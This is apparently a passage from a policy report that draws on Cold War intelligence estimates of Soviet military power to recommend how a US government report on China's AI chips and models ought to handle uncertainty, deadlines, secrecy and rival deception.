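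Before the CIA revised its estimates, a paper released by the Department of Defense (1975) argued that the true share was probably 10–20% and that the CIA's 6–8% was unconvincing. The CIA could have given Congress a useful warning by printing that range beside its own. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, an article from the time, reported that at least four congressional committees planned to examine the estimates after the revision.

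The new figure could also mean either that Soviet leaders were more determined to arm than Americans had thought or that they were getting less for their money. A large estimate of Chinese AI subsidies would be just as ambiguous unless the report also showed how many working chips and data centres the money had produced.

### "Soviet Military Power"

The Pentagon's public booklets on Soviet forces are probably the closest precedent for a public AI report. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Military Power* (1990) lists nine editions, starting in September 1981. The first appeared while the Reagan administration was seeking a large increase in military spending, and officials hoped it would persuade people who doubted the Soviet threat.

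The 1985 edition said the Soviet Union already had ground-based lasers that could interfere with American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seeking ‘Star Wars’ Monopoly, Weinberger Says*. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, by Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, records a July 1989 visit by a group of Americans to the laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The visitors concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite in orbit, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

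The Pentagon stood by its claim, and a former Pentagon adviser said the Soviets had duped the visitors. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, points out that the Soviets could have removed equipment before the visit. He also says they launched a one-megawatt laser in 1987. The spacecraft never reached orbit, and other accounts describe it as a test model without a working laser. The visit is therefore good evidence about the laser the Americans saw, but not about the whole Soviet programme.

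The booklet was partly right about another site, a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*, the American group agreed that the radar violated a treaty but found it suitable only for early warning, not for directing a missile defence. Satellite photographs had shown the radar's location, but the Pentagon had to infer much of what the radar could do.

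Institutional interest probably encouraged the Pentagon to choose the more alarming interpretation. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who visited Sary Shagan, guessed that the site had brought the American missile-defence programme an extra $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*. He was a critic of the programme, and nobody can verify his figure. But readers in 1985 could have noticed that the booklet credited the lasers with "some capability" against satellites. That phrase could describe either a nuisance or a weapon, and it was much harder to check than an estimate of the laser's power would have been.

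The GAO, Congress's audit office, later found similar problems in secret assessments. Its *Triad Summary* concluded that the government had greatly overestimated the Soviet threats it used to justify the B-2 bomber. GAO also found that the government had exaggerated the danger to American missile silos by overstating the accuracy, explosive power and reliability of Soviet missiles. *The U.S. Nuclear Triad* (Chelimsky 1993) presented the findings to the Senate, based on eight classified reports from September 1992, nine months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Congress could ask GAO to audit the first AI report within a year, while members could still use the results.

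### Late reports and scarce analysts

Even an accurate report is of little use if it arrives after Congress has made its decisions. If the China AI Power Report Act became law in late December 2026 and Commerce delivered the first report six months late, members would get it in late December 2027, probably after they had finished that year's defence bill. Commerce's overdue report for 2024 suggests such a delay would not be surprising.

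Congress can penalise officials who miss deadlines. The Senate's version of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill would restrict some Pentagon officials' travel until they meet certain objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). A similar rule could limit travel by senior Commerce officials until Congress receives the AI report. This would put pressure on the people who decide priorities rather than on the analysts. It could also encourage Commerce to send a thin report on time, so the law should specify a few numbers that every report must contain.

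More staff would help with some parts of the report but not others. In early 1960 the CIA's analysis directorate had the equivalent of only 10–12 full-time analysts trying to find where the Soviet Union was deploying its long-range missiles. Inlow said they could not study all the evidence the government already had. But he thought doubling or tripling their number might not speed up progress much over the next year or two, because the most important evidence was missing.

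The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has lost staff while its licensing delays have grown, is in a similar position. Extra analysts could quickly get more out of its licence files, for example by matching approved sales with deliveries, but no number of analysts could work out a Chinese factory's yield from those files. Congress should therefore fund new sources, such as chip teardowns and foreign company records, as well as new staff.

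### What secrecy costs

In January 1960 CIA Director Allen Dulles had to explain to senators why estimates of Soviet missiles had fallen. The previous defence secretary had said the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, who led the hearing, wanted to know why the government had changed its "yardstick".

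Dulles replied that the agencies also had better evidence. But when Senator Stuart Symington pressed him about failed Soviet tests, Dulles said the sources were too sensitive to discuss. The senators remained sceptical, although the new estimate was closer to the truth. Commerce would face the same suspicion if it halved its estimate of Chinese chip output and put the explanation in a classified annex.

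Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. SemiAnalysis could challenge the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips only because an official had stated it in public.

An agency can often publish a conclusion without revealing its source. In 1961 the CIA had secret Soviet military documents from Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a spy in Moscow. Garthoff describes how analysts used them in an estimate of Soviet strategy without citing them, which allowed more officials to read the estimate. The Commerce Department could likewise use its evidence on chip output without citing it.

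If estimates are published, officials may be tempted to choose numbers that support the administration's policy. Senator Hart therefore wanted the formal estimates to stay highly classified, and wanted a more orderly way of informing the public to replace selective leaks. But Team B showed that political pressure can also affect secret estimates, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. For basic quantities such as chip production, publishing a range is probably better.

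### Whether a yearly report can keep up

A yearly report is frequent enough for some subjects. Chip factories take years to build, and a five-year trend in equipment purchases will still be useful after six months. AI models change much faster: four leading Chinese models came out between April and August 2026, and a report that Commerce finished at the end of June would have missed two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

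Quarterly reports would reduce this problem but would require four rounds of writing and security clearance a year. They could also make ordinary variation look important, since the measured gap between American and Chinese models depends on which country released a model last.

A better arrangement would be one full report a year, a two-page update after six months, and a short notice whenever something important changes. The September 1961 missile estimate was an interim update. If the agencies had waited for their next annual estimate, officials would have spent months longer planning against hundreds of missiles that did not exist.

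The law should define which developments are important enough to require a notice, because officials could otherwise delay bad news. For example, it could require one within 30 days if Commerce changed its estimate of Chinese chip output by more than a quarter, or if a Chinese model matched the best American model in cyber tests. CAISI already tests individual models, so these notices would add less work than a full report. But CAISI stopped publishing its results on Chinese censorship without any change in the law, which is a good reason to make the notices compulsory.

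### How the rival responds

A rival can hide its capabilities, exaggerate them, or do both. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. A CIA paper in June treated this as fact. Two years later Penkovsky reported that senior Soviet generals thought Khrushchev was bluffing.

The bluff did not serve Moscow well. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and by 1961 it had far more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union.

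Chinese companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their production. Huawei might exaggerate its output to attract customers or convince Americans that export controls have failed. It might also hide chips that contain smuggled memory. Analysts should therefore compare production targets with evidence that is harder to fake, such as chips in customers' data centres, purchases of parts and electricity use, rather than cut every Chinese claim by a fixed percentage.

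An American report would also help China to find the sources behind it. If Commerce wrote that a factory had a yield of 43%, and only twenty people knew that number, Chinese security services would have a short list of suspects. A range of 35–50% would reveal much less, and Congress would lose little because the other inputs to a production estimate are also uncertain. Analysts should save copies of useful Chinese tenders and company documents before the report appears, since officials in China may remove them once they see Americans are reading them.

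The rival may also change its plans in response to American policy. Garthoff criticises Cold War analysts for treating Soviet forces as fixed when they were partly a reaction to American ones. If a report led Congress to tighten chip controls, Beijing might spend more on its own factories, which would make the report's forecast too low. Commerce should therefore state which policies each forecast assumes, so readers can tell a bad forecast from a changed situation.

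### A checklist for readers

The Senate committee that investigated Team B wanted estimates to show disagreements, assumptions and evidence openly, and to highlight findings that made earlier estimates false. Its advice and the Cold War cases suggest five checks for a report on a rival's AI:

- Important estimates have ranges, and the report says how likely the true number is to fall inside them. Over several years, about nine in ten results should fall inside ranges that claim 90% confidence.
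- The methods are clear enough for an outsider to repeat the main calculations. The report also says which places, companies or types of chip its authors could not see.
- Last year's forecasts appear beside what happened. If the authors have changed a definition, they have recalculated the older figures too.
- Agencies that disagree give their own numbers and reasons in the text. A vague sentence that every department can accept is a bad sign.
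- Comparisons use the same units, periods and assumptions for both countries. Critics called the Soviet addition of 1,050 strategic missiles and bombers in 1968–72 unprecedented, but Garthoff notes that the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years.
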